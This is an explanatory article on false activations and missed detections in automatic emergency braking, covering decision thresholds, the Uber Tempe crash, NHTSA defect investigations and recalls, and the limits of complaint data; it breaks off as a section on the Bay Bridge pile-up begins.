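With these settings, the car in the example would start braking 28 metres from the stalled car, about 5 metres too late, and hit it at just over 30 km/h. The 1.25-second limit allows a full stop only below about 65 km/h. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the rule for junctions, so the example doesn't test their system, but it illustrates how a fixed time limit leaves too little distance to stop at higher speeds.

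According to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), however, too high a limit makes AEB hypersensitive and leads to false activations. A driver who habitually changes lanes two seconds before reaching a slower car would set off a system with a three-second limit every time.

### What the driver may still do

How long a driver can wait before steering around an obstacle depends on how far the car has to move sideways:

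time needed to steer clear = √(2 × sideways distance / sideways acceleration)

In an example with invented figures, a car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres at any speed, whereas the time needed to brake grows with speed. At 80 km/h, the driver can still steer around an obstacle more than half a second after it has become too late to stop. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) waits until steering can no longer avoid the obstacle, the car hits it at about 54 km/h. Below about 40 km/h, AEB can wait that long and still stop the car in time.

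Zimmermann and colleagues measured the effect of waiting for the driver to steer by simulating 925 real German junction crashes in which a car ran into the side of another car or a bicycle. AEB with one radar and one camera prevented 36.4 percent of them. It failed to prevent another 14.5 percent because it waited for the driver to steer, and 27.7 percent because it assumed full braking was available when the road was slippery. When the researchers gave the system the true grip of the road and removed the steering condition, it prevented 62.3 percent. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The simulation also included only crashes, so it couldn't count how often a system that didn't wait would have braked for a driver who was about to steer.

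The driver may also be about to brake. *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios* (2018) describes predicting that action as one key to reducing false collision warnings. A system that expects the driver to brake can withhold the warning, but if the prediction is wrong, it could fail to warn a driver who is looking at a phone.

### Warning, gentle braking and full braking

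AEB can respond in stages. In the usual sequence, described in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021), the car warns the driver when the time to collision drops below a threshold, then brakes if the driver does not respond. One version raises the threshold on slippery roads, where stopping takes longer.

Some systems brake gently before they brake fully. Zimmermann and colleagues use 4 m/s² for partial braking and 9 m/s² for full braking. A false activation lasting one second would slow a car from 80 to about 66 km/h with partial braking, and to about 48 km/h with full braking. Full braking needs a rating under the industry's safety-integrity scheme, which sets how rigorously engineers must guard a function against faults. Zimmermann and colleagues consider that braking up to 4 m/s² does not need one. The system can therefore brake partially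 based on less trustworthy information, in their case radio messages from other vehicles.

The simulated car prevented 88.3 percent of the crashes when it could brake partially from two seconds before the predicted crash, then fully in a second stage. For that figure, the researchers assumed that every vehicle sends messages and every message arrives. When they shortened the two seconds to 1.25, the share fell to 75.5 percent, so much of the benefit came from braking early.

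Braking earlier also requires predicting further ahead. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 80 km/h must start braking almost three seconds before the predicted collision to stop in time. In those seconds the other driver may turn or slow down, which can make the braking unnecessary or bring the point of collision closer. Unexpected steering by either vehicle was the most common reason partial braking alone failed to prevent a crash.

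### Why rare emergencies make false alarms hard to avoid

A hypothetical system decides ten times a second whether to brake and gives a false alarm once in a million decisions. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it brakes falsely about once every 28 hours, or about every 1,700 miles at 60 mph.

Someone who drives an hour a day would experience 13 false stops a year. If the same person needs emergency braking once in ten years, the system brakes falsely about 130 times for every real emergency, even if it never misses one. To get down to one false stop per real emergency, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 130 million decisions.

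Requiring several detections in a row before braking would make false stops extremely rare if false alarms were independent. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each decision, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion billion. At ten decisions a second, that is one false stop in about three billion years.

Multiplying the per-frame error rates fails because, as with misread signs, the cause of an error often persists from frame to frame. If nine out of ten false alarms last a single frame and the tenth comes from a shadow that misleads the system for a second, or ten frames, requiring three detections in a row removes only the single-frame errors. False stops become ten times rarer, about one every 280 hours. Requiring six detections doesn't reduce them further, because the shadow lasts longer than six frames.

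A better estimate starts from the conditions that cause false alarms. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests measuring how often such a condition occurs, then how likely the car is to brake falsely when it does. If a car meets one misleading shadow per 100 miles and brakes for one in 20, it brakes falsely once every 2,000 miles on average. This rate doesn't depend on how many frames the designers counted separately.

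Waiting for confirmation also delays braking. At ten detections per second, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 80 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time. Pan and colleagues' monitor checks lidar scans ten times a second and varies the wait according to the evidence. It usually needs two consecutive scans to brake for a newly detected object in the car's path, but it needs three to brake based on predicted motion. One scan is enough if a new object is very close and blocks enough of the path.

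They tested the rule at up to 30 km/h in simulated encounters with small targets crossing the road. The monitor braked for 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76 percent, with a false-positive rate of 1.12 percent. A collision counted as avoidable if braking at the first scan that showed the target in the path would have prevented it, so waiting for a second scan left the monitor less time to brake than this definition assumed. The simulated measurement errors were independent from scan to scan, which is the kind of error confirmation handles best, so the test provides little evidence about shadows and other persistent errors.

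The count toward braking can also restart if a real obstacle briefly disappears from the sensor data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

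### How sure is sure enough?

Designers can set the threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking makes sense when the expected cost of not braking is higher:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false stop

Rearranged, this gives the lowest probability at which the car should brake:

threshold = cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a miss)

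*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) scores alarms by how bad each kind of error is, and gives an example in which a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for braking is then 1/11, or 9 percent. In the earlier fusion example, radar and camera together made an obstacle 81 percent likely, so the car should brake. If glare blinded the camera, radar alone made an obstacle only 5 to 6 percent likely, so the car should not brake. But if a missed collision is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 4.8 percent and the car should brake on the radar report alone.

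The calculation also shows why braking in stages makes sense. Suppose a false hard stop does 1 unit of harm and preventing a crash brings 10 units of benefit. If gentle braking brings half the benefit and does a tenth of the harm, it is worthwhile once the probability that the hazard is real exceeds about 2 percent, while hard braking is better only above about 15 percent. These values are invented, but gentle braking will have a lower threshold than hard braking whenever it reduces the harm of a false stop by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of a real one.

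In practice, the harm from each kind of error varies from moment to moment. A false stop is worse with a lorry close behind, and a miss is worse at high speed. The formula also assumes that the car must decide now. While there is still plenty of room to stop, waiting for another frame adds little risk and may show whether the detection is real. The software can therefore use a higher confidence threshold early on and lower it as the last moment to brake approaches.

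The rule depends on an accurate probability, and a neural network's confidence score often isn't one. False stops may also do harm that a count of crashes leaves out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports a pilot's view of a system that automatically pulls aircraft up before they hit the ground. The pilot thought a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. Drivers may likewise switch off automatic braking if it stops the car for shadows.

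### Limiting the harm of a wrong decision

Since no threshold eliminates false alarms, designers also limit what the system can do when it is wrong, for example by restricting the speeds at which it can brake. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that AEB systems of the time ran only at low speed because false braking is more dangerous at high speed, and that makers accepted more missed detections to keep false ones extremely rare. A speed limit on AEB removes protection where crashes are most severe, since a car has four times as much kinetic energy at 100 km/h as at 50. The paper argues for gentler braking that builds up gradually, which could work at high speed and with a lower threshold.

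If braking force is capped, a car can't brake harder to make up for a late detection. Suppose a van changes lanes and reveals a stalled car 40 metres ahead. A car travelling at 80 km/h can stop in time with full braking. With braking capped at 4 m/s², it would hit the stalled car at about 50 km/h.

Many systems also let the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. This is useful on an empty road, but a driver may need about a second to react, and in that time full braking takes more than 30 km/h off the car's speed. The override also works when the driver is making a mistake. For example, a driver who pulls out at a junction without seeing an approaching car is accelerating just when AEB should brake. In the Bosch simulations, even the two-stage system failed to prevent 11.7 percent of the crashes, and the rule against braking while the car accelerates accounted for more than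 a third of those failures.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. This was the opposite of a false activation, because the car did not brake when it should have.

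According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Braking at less than 2 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time. The table, based on the data in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, shows how the software interpreted the detections.

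| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
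| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. In Herzberg's case, that history showed that she was moving steadily across the road.

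Even when the software had kept the same class long enough to use some history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only after consistently classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

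At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency. Under that definition, avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

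After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision within Uber's limits. Braking within those limits could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If braking had started immediately but built up no faster than Uber then allowed, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s², which is more than Uber's limit of 7 but less than the 9 that police found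 the car could achieve on that road. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

Volvo's own AEB was off because Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at almost exactly 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. A track test by Thatcham Research gives the result some independent support, as a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

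### Did the fear of false alarms cause the crash?

The software kept Herzberg on its list of objects throughout and repeatedly predicted the wrong path for her. Early accounts of the crash suggested that it had detected her and dismissed the detection. 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a blog post from the time, recalls a leaked claim that the software had classified her as a "false positive", and notes that the NTSB's first report didn't include that claim. The data published later don't support it either.

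The common lesson, that suppressing false alarms causes missed detections, therefore fits only the last part of the sequence. Of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, 4.4 had passed before the pause began. Correct prediction during that time would have let the car slow down gently. Uber and Volvo said the factory AEB was off because of technical conflicts, so turning it off isn't evidence of a trade-off with false alarms.

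The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

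The pause still made the outcome worse, and it made the car depend on the operator when she was least likely to be ready. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system. It objected to combining the pause with a ban on hard braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Such a ban rules out hard braking even when it would mean hitting someone at 20 mph instead of 39.

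Uber's later changes suggest that better prediction can reduce missed detections without adding false alarms. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also removed the pause and reported no increase in false hard braking. But by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this doesn't show how often the software would have braked falsely at 45 mph in Tempe.

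## Defect investigations and the danger to traffic behind

An unneeded stop on an empty road startles the driver and delays the trip by a few seconds, but with traffic behind, it can cause a rear-end crash. The risk depends on how much speed the car loses, how close the next vehicle is, and how soon its driver reacts. These factors help explain why some US investigations into false braking list dozens of reported crashes, while the one with the most reports lists none.

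### How much of the gap a slowdown uses up

Suppose one car follows another at the same speed. The car ahead slows, and the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way, but T seconds later. The follower spends T seconds longer at the old speed and T seconds less at the new one, so the gap shrinks by the difference between the two speeds multiplied by T:

gap lost = speed lost by the car ahead × reaction delay

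At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a gap of 1.5 seconds is 47 metres. If the car ahead instantly loses 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 13 metres to 34. If the car ahead instantly stops, the gap has closed completely by the time the driver behind reacts.

The formula doesn't include how hard the car ahead brakes. Losing 20 mph gradually shortens the gap by the same 13 metres as losing it suddenly, provided the follower can brake as hard as the car ahead. But harder braking makes a collision more severe. While both cars brake at the same rate, their closing speed is that rate multiplied by the follower's reaction delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a tailgater would hit a car braking at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²) at a closing speed of 27 mph. If the car ahead braked at 3 m/s², the closing speed would be 10 mph.

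A heavy truck may brake less hard than the car ahead of it, which adds a second term:

extra gap lost = (speed lost² / 2) × (1 / truck's deceleration − 1 / car's deceleration)

The table compares four following vehicles at 70 mph. The truck example uses invented decelerations of 5 m/s² for the truck and 8 m/s² for the car ahead.

| Vehicle behind | Gap at the start | Reaction delay | Gap needed for a 20 mph slowdown | Gap needed for a full stop |
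|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a 1.5-second gap | 47 m | 1.5 s | 13 m | 47 m |
| Tailgating car | 16 m | 1.5 s | 13 m | 47 m |
| Car with a distracted driver | 47 m | 2.5 s | 22 m | 78 m |
| Heavy truck | 47 m | 1.5 s | 16 m | 84 m |

Even the tailgater, half a second behind, avoids a collision in a 20 mph slowdown, though with only 2 metres to spare. Slowing by more than 23 mph would cause a crash. The truck's weaker brakes make little difference in the 20 mph slowdown, but in a full stop the truck would hit the car at about 43 mph.

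Stopping distance varies from truck to truck. Lewie Pugh of OOIDA, a truck drivers' association, told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker with liquid moving inside stops very differently from a trailer full of paper towels, as Land Line reported.

A short slowdown also leaves time for a following driver who isn't looking. If the car ahead loses 20 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by 9 metres, then by another 9 for every second the car stays at the lower speed. A follower 47 metres back who doesn't brake at all would hit it after about six seconds. The driver of the car ahead can usually prevent this by noticing the false braking and pressing the accelerator. But if the car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the same follower hits it in less than three and a half seconds.

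The reaction delay depends partly on the brake lights. Daimler Truck's *Freightliner and Western Star Brake Light Illumination* (2025) announced a recall of trucks whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) could, in certain circumstances, apply the brakes without turning on the lights. Land Line traced the fault to software in the module that controls the signals and listed models from 2025 and 2026. The fault is dangerous even when the braking is needed, because without brake lights the driver behind has to notice that the truck is getting closer. If that takes one extra second, a 20 mph slowdown uses up 22 metres of the gap instead of 13.

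### What NHTSA's files contain

NHTSA investigates a suspected defect in two stages. It first opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects complaints and asks the manufacturer for records. If the problem still looks serious, it begins an engineering analysis of how often the problem occurs and how dangerous it is. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* notes that the first stage rarely leads to a forced recall, but manufacturers often recall vehicles during an investigation.

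File numbers beginning with PE mark preliminary evaluations, and those beginning with EA mark engineering analyses. The crash and injury columns count reports that NHTSA thinks may relate to the alleged defect, so they don't show that false braking caused each crash.

| File | Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Reports from all sources | Crashes | Injury incidents | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
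| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, PE22002 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed 29 June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, EA24002 | 1,732,000 at the start, later more model years | 1,294 | – | 47 | 93 | Open in early 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, EA25002 | 295,125 | 106 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Pending in December 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas 2018–2019, PE23017 | 156,376 | 69 | 264 | 2 | 8 | Upgraded 18 December 2024 |
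| Volkswagen Atlas 2019, EA24004 | 101,066 | 44 | 187 | 1 | 4 | Pending in March 2026 |
| Daimler trucks, EA25006 | about 250,000 | 32 | 347 | 24 | 13, plus one fatal incident | Active in November 2026 |

The two Volkswagen rows overlap, because the engineering analysis continues the preliminary evaluation for the 2019 cars only.

**Tesla.** The Tesla investigation covered adaptive cruise control and Tesla's supervised driving functions, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It is the only one in the table that does not concern AEB. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres. The cars didn't stop or leave their lane, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

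NHTSA identified no collisions and concluded that the braking did not reduce the distance to the vehicle behind enough to cause one. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July, citing NHTSA's judgement that the demonstrated hazard was low.

That judgement fits the calculation, although the calculation shows how little room a tailgater has. If all 25,900 reports describe separate events and any crash would have come to light, finding no crashes gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about one crash per 8,600 events. That rate is low for each event, but it doesn't show how many crashes a large fleet would have, because nobody knows how many unneeded slowdowns drivers never reported.

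NHTSA took more than four years to close the investigation, without any action by Tesla. It said that closing the file does not rule out a safety defect and that it may act again if circumstances change. NHTSA can also close a file because the case is moving to the next stage, as it did with the Volkswagen preliminary evaluation.

The Daimler file has far fewer reports but many more crashes. About 7 percent of its 347 reports involve a crash. NHTSA's summary mentions one report with a fatality, but the accompanying table lists one fatal incident and zero people killed. The summary doesn't explain the difference.

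Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. A vehicle behind would lose just over 3 metres of following distance, which is rarely enough to cause a crash. But Land Line reported that in some complaints the truck stopped completely in its lane. These events are much more dangerous. The typical speed loss is therefore a poor measure of the risk if a small share of the events are full stops.

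The high share of crashes may also reflect which events get reported. A fleet may have little reason to tell the manufacturer about a brief slowdown of 5 mph, but it will probably report a collision. Of the 24 crash reports, 21 came from Daimler's records and three from complaints to NHTSA.

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of the Volkswagen Atlas in *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) and opened an engineering analysis in a second document with the same title (2024). It narrowed the case to the 2019 model because that model had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model's rate was similar to that of the comparable vehicles.

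The 2019 cars had 1.9 reports per 1,000, compared with 1.4 per 1,000 for the 2018 cars. The 2018 rate comes from subtracting the 2019 figures from the combined ones, which leaves 77 reports for about 55,000 cars. The older cars had more time to collect reports, so the difference would probably be larger over equal periods. This suggests that something changed between the two model years, although NHTSA does not name a cause.

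In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), NHTSA opened the analysis of the Honda Insight and Passport and added the 2023 Passport. The document's table lists three injury incidents, while its text mentions two reports of injury. As of the latest listings on the website CarComplaints, neither the Honda investigation (*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, 2025) nor the Atlas investigation (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024) had led to a recall.

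### Honda's explanations for the Accord and CR-V

NHTSA opened its larger Honda investigation in February 2022 with 278 complaints, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022). By the time it upgraded the investigation in 2024, the agency had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. The upgrade extended the investigation to CR-Vs and Accords from 2020 to 2022. The higher figures in the table also include reports from other sources, such as Honda's own records.

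Honda suggested that some customers had an "inadequate understanding" of its Collision Mitigation Braking System, its name for AEB. According to NHTSA, many owners said dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Volkswagen gave almost the same explanation for the Atlas, and its customers reported similar responses from dealers.

Some complaints plausibly come from drivers misunderstanding automatic emergency braking. The system may brake for a car that is turning off the road ahead, and a driver who expects that car to clear the lane will think the braking was false. But many owners described braking with nothing in front of them, which misunderstanding does not explain. If such braking is normal operation, these owners have understood the system correctly and are complaining about its design.

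In March 2026, a federal jury in California heard a class action over the same braking system. The lawsuit began in 2018, covered 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, and included more than 100,000 drivers. In closing arguments, Honda's lawyer said the system was not perfect but was not defective by industry standards, Varona (2026) reported in *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*.

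The jury rejected the contract claims but reached no verdict on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). The contract verdict did not settle whether the cars brake without cause, because a jury can accept that they sometimes do and still find that Honda did not break a contract.

On 24 July, less than four months after the verdict, Honda announced a software update for the model years in the lawsuit, except the LX version of the CR-V. In its *Product Update* (2026), Honda told technicians that because of "software programming issues" in the driver-assistance system, "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur". In a memo to dealers that day, Erik Blank (2026), Honda's manager of recalls, gave the same cause and said the company expected to start notifying owners in late August.

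A week later Honda replaced the bulletin. The background section of the second version of *Product Update* (2026) no longer mentions the software issues. Honda wrote instead that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the system slows the car. The repair appears unchanged, because both versions list the same three program numbers and allow the same 0.3 hours of labour.

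Some customers may have misunderstood the system, but the first version is significant evidence that misunderstanding is not the complete explanation. Honda had identified a condition in its own software that could slow the car unexpectedly, and the later wording does not retract that. Neither version specifies how many events the software caused, or whether the fault lies in detecting objects, predicting their paths or deciding to brake.

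The second version also states that the software covers AEB, adaptive cruise control and a system that responds when the car drifts off the road. The repair table labels the program "ACC / CMBS", Honda's abbreviations for adaptive cruise control and AEB. The same program apparently serves both functions, so some of the braking that owners blamed on AEB may have come from cruise control.

The campaign, which Honda calls a product update rather than a recall, leaves out the 2021 and 2022 Accords and the 2020 to 2022 CR-Vs, which are part of NHTSA's investigation. In a March 2026 complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), the owner of a 2021 Accord said that the car had braked at two places in town where a bridge cast a dark shadow on the road, and that the car behind had almost hit it at one of them. As with the truck drivers who blamed shadows, the bridge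 itself could have set off the braking. Unlike most complaints, this one gives locations where an engineer could try to reproduce the problem.

### Recalls with a known cause

In October 2021, Tesla found the cause of a false braking problem in less than a day. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released new software late on Saturday 23 October to drivers testing an early version of Full Self-Driving. Reports of false collision warnings and false activations of AEB began the next morning.

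The computer in these cars has two chips, one of which can be in a low-power state while the car is parked and monitoring its surroundings or waiting for its owner to call it remotely. A fault in the new software could break the communication between the chips when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should, and the system could report a negative velocity for other vehicles.

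Tesla doesn't explain how irregular processing produced the wrong velocity. A likely reason is that a camera system estimates speed from changes between frames, so an error in the timing of the frames causes an error in speed. Suppose a car 40 metres ahead is travelling at the same speed as the Tesla, 30 metres per second. The gap isn't closing, so the cars aren't on course to collide. If the software wrongly calculates that the other car is coming towards the Tesla at 5 metres per second, the gap appears to be closing at 35 metres per second, which would mean a collision in 1.1 seconds. AEB would then brake hard because of the speed error, even though the software had detected a real car and located it correctly.

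Tesla cancelled the release for cars that hadn't installed it. For those that had, it either restored older software or switched off collision warnings and AEB. Switching them off stopped the false braking but also removed the protection. By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reliably reproduce the fault, and on Monday they began sending out a corrected version. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that might be related and knew of no crashes or injuries.

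All the affected Teslas had received new software on the same weekend, so Tesla could compare the old and new versions and look for the step that triggered the fault. Honda's complaints came from several model years over a long period, which makes such a comparison much harder. The speed of Tesla's fix therefore doesn't show that Honda could have found its problem in a day.

Mazda recalled 35,390 Mazda3 cars from 2019 and 2020 for false activations of AEB. In its statement on the recall, Mazda (2019) blamed incorrect programming of the control software, which could make the car detect an obstacle that wasn't there and brake, in some cases to a stop. Mazda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-907* (2019) estimates that 1 percent of the recalled cars, or about 350, have the defect, whereas Tesla's estimate for its own recalled cars was 100 percent.

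Mazda attributed the fault to the software but did not identify what the software misread. Other recalls were more specific about what triggered the braking. Toyota and Lexus cars braked for steel plates, and Ford pickups braked for reflective trucks. In the Paccar recall, the cause was a radar setting that the software failed to save.

None of these recalls was attributed to a neural network failing on an unfamiliar scene. Tesla's recall involved neural networks, but they failed because of how the computer ran them. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar scenes rarely cause false braking, because such causes are harder to establish. An engineer can reproduce a broken connection between two chips and show that a correction removes it. If a network mistakes an unusual shadow for a car, the engineer needs the images recorded at that moment, and there may be no single faulty instruction to correct.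 A manufacturer may improve the network with more training and never publish a cause.

### What complaint counts can show

NHTSA's totals do not all measure the same thing. In the Honda Insight, Volkswagen and Daimler files, the total is the number of individual vehicles, so several reports about one car count once. For the 2019 Atlas, Volkswagen's 226 reports and NHTSA's 44 complaints make 270 in all but concern only 187 cars.

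Tesla's total of 25,900 excludes duplicate submissions but apparently counts repeated events in the same car. The file also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the reports, the listed cars average seven reports each, and about five Teslas in every 1,000 have at least one. The corresponding rate per 1,000 is 1.9 for the 2019 Atlas, 1.6 for the Honda Insight and Passport, and 1.4 for the Daimler trucks. On that basis, Tesla's rate is roughly three times the others', a much smaller gap than the raw totals suggest.

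Totals also grow when NHTSA obtains more records, so an increase does not mean that the vehicles have begun to brake falsely more often. NHTSA opened the Daimler investigation in May 2023 based on 18 complaints. Two years later the total was 347, mostly from reports that Daimler had received. The Volkswagen file grew from 60 reports at its opening to 264 for the same reason, while direct complaints to NHTSA rose only from 59 to 69.

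News about a defect prompts owners to report events they would otherwise have ignored. Complaints about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 on 16 February 2022, when NHTSA opened its investigation. The rise came before the investigation opened, so the opening can't explain it. The AEB recall might have contributed, since Tesla planned to send letters to owners on 28 December. The recall involved a different fault, but other owners could have read about it and recognised something similar in their own cars.

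Another 868 complaints arrived after the investigation opened. NHTSA counts 67 incidents from 2024 onwards. If those 67 are complaints to the agency, about 800 arrived between February 2022 and the end of 2023, although Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in the first weeks of that period. The updates may have taken time to work, or owners may have reported older events after hearing about the investigation. Sorting the complaints by date of braking rather than filing would help distinguish these explanations.

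Besides better software and lost interest, the later decline may reflect owners who sold their cars or stopped using cruise control.

A rate per vehicle does not show how often a vehicle brakes falsely per mile. Suppose a long-haul truck covers 100,000 miles a year and a family car 12,000. If both models have the same number of reports per 1,000 vehicles over the same period, the truck has about one-eighth as many per mile. For adaptive cruise control, the relevant distance is the miles driven with the function on, which owners' complaints don't include.

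Comparisons are more informative when the vehicles and their use are similar. NHTSA's comparison of the Atlas with other Volkswagens is therefore more informative than a comparison with a truck. So is its finding that Daimler trucks with one make of braking system had more reports than identical models with another. NHTSA also found that versions 2.0, 4.0 and 5.0 of Daimler's own system had similar failure rates. The newer versions therefore failed about as often as the older ones if the agency allowed for the time each had been on the road, which it does not state.

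Drivers' willingness to report a fault can also vary more than the fault itself. Tesla received its 39 reports about the faulty release within two days, or 3.3 per 1,000 cars. Reports about the Atlas came to 1.9 per 1,000 over several years. The Tesla release may have caused much more frequent braking, but its users had also volunteered to test new software and were probably quicker to report a problem than the average owner.

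A dealer's test drive is unlikely to reproduce a rare fault. If a car brakes falsely once every 2,000 miles on average, a ten-mile drive has only about a 0.5 percent chance of showing it. The dealer would have to drive about 6,000 miles without an event to be 95 percent confident that the car brakes falsely less than once every 2,000 miles.

If the cause is specific to a place, the route of a test drive matters more than its distance. A dealer could drive for weeks without passing under the bridge where the Accord had the problem, or could pass under it on a cloudy day when there was no shadow. A test drive that doesn't reproduce the problem therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the owner's account, and the dealer still hasn't found a fault to repair.

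A driver who reports braking on a clear road may have missed a real hazard or mistaken braking by cruise control for automatic emergency braking. To establish the cause, an investigator needs to know which function commanded the braking, which object triggered it and whether that object was in the car's path. This requires recorded data from the vehicle, ideally with camera images.

Crash reports have the same weakness. A driver who has been hit from behind may blame AEB for a stop that the traffic required. Reports can also leave out crashes that false braking did cause. The driver behind sees the car ahead slow down but can't tell that its software applied the brakes. If the driver in front assumes the braking was necessary, the collision looks like an ordinary case of following too closely, and neither driver has a reason to report it to NHTSA.

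## Unneeded stops and swerves by self-driving cars

A driver can end a needless slowdown by pressing the accelerator, but a car with an automated driving system may have nobody to do this. The car keeps braking until the software corrects its mistake, and by then it may have stopped in a lane with moving traffic. A remote assistant can help a stopped car move on, but a vehicle close behind can hit it within a few seconds. The software also steers, so the car may swerve around an obstacle that does not exist.

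### The Bay Bridge pile-up

The best-known crash blamed on such behaviour involved a car supervised by a human driver. On 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S changed into the far-left lane of the San Francisco Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. The Intercept (2023), which obtained the surveillance video, reported that eight vehicles crashed and nine people were injured, including a two-year-old child. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on, and that the car's left signal and then its brakes "activated" before it moved over.

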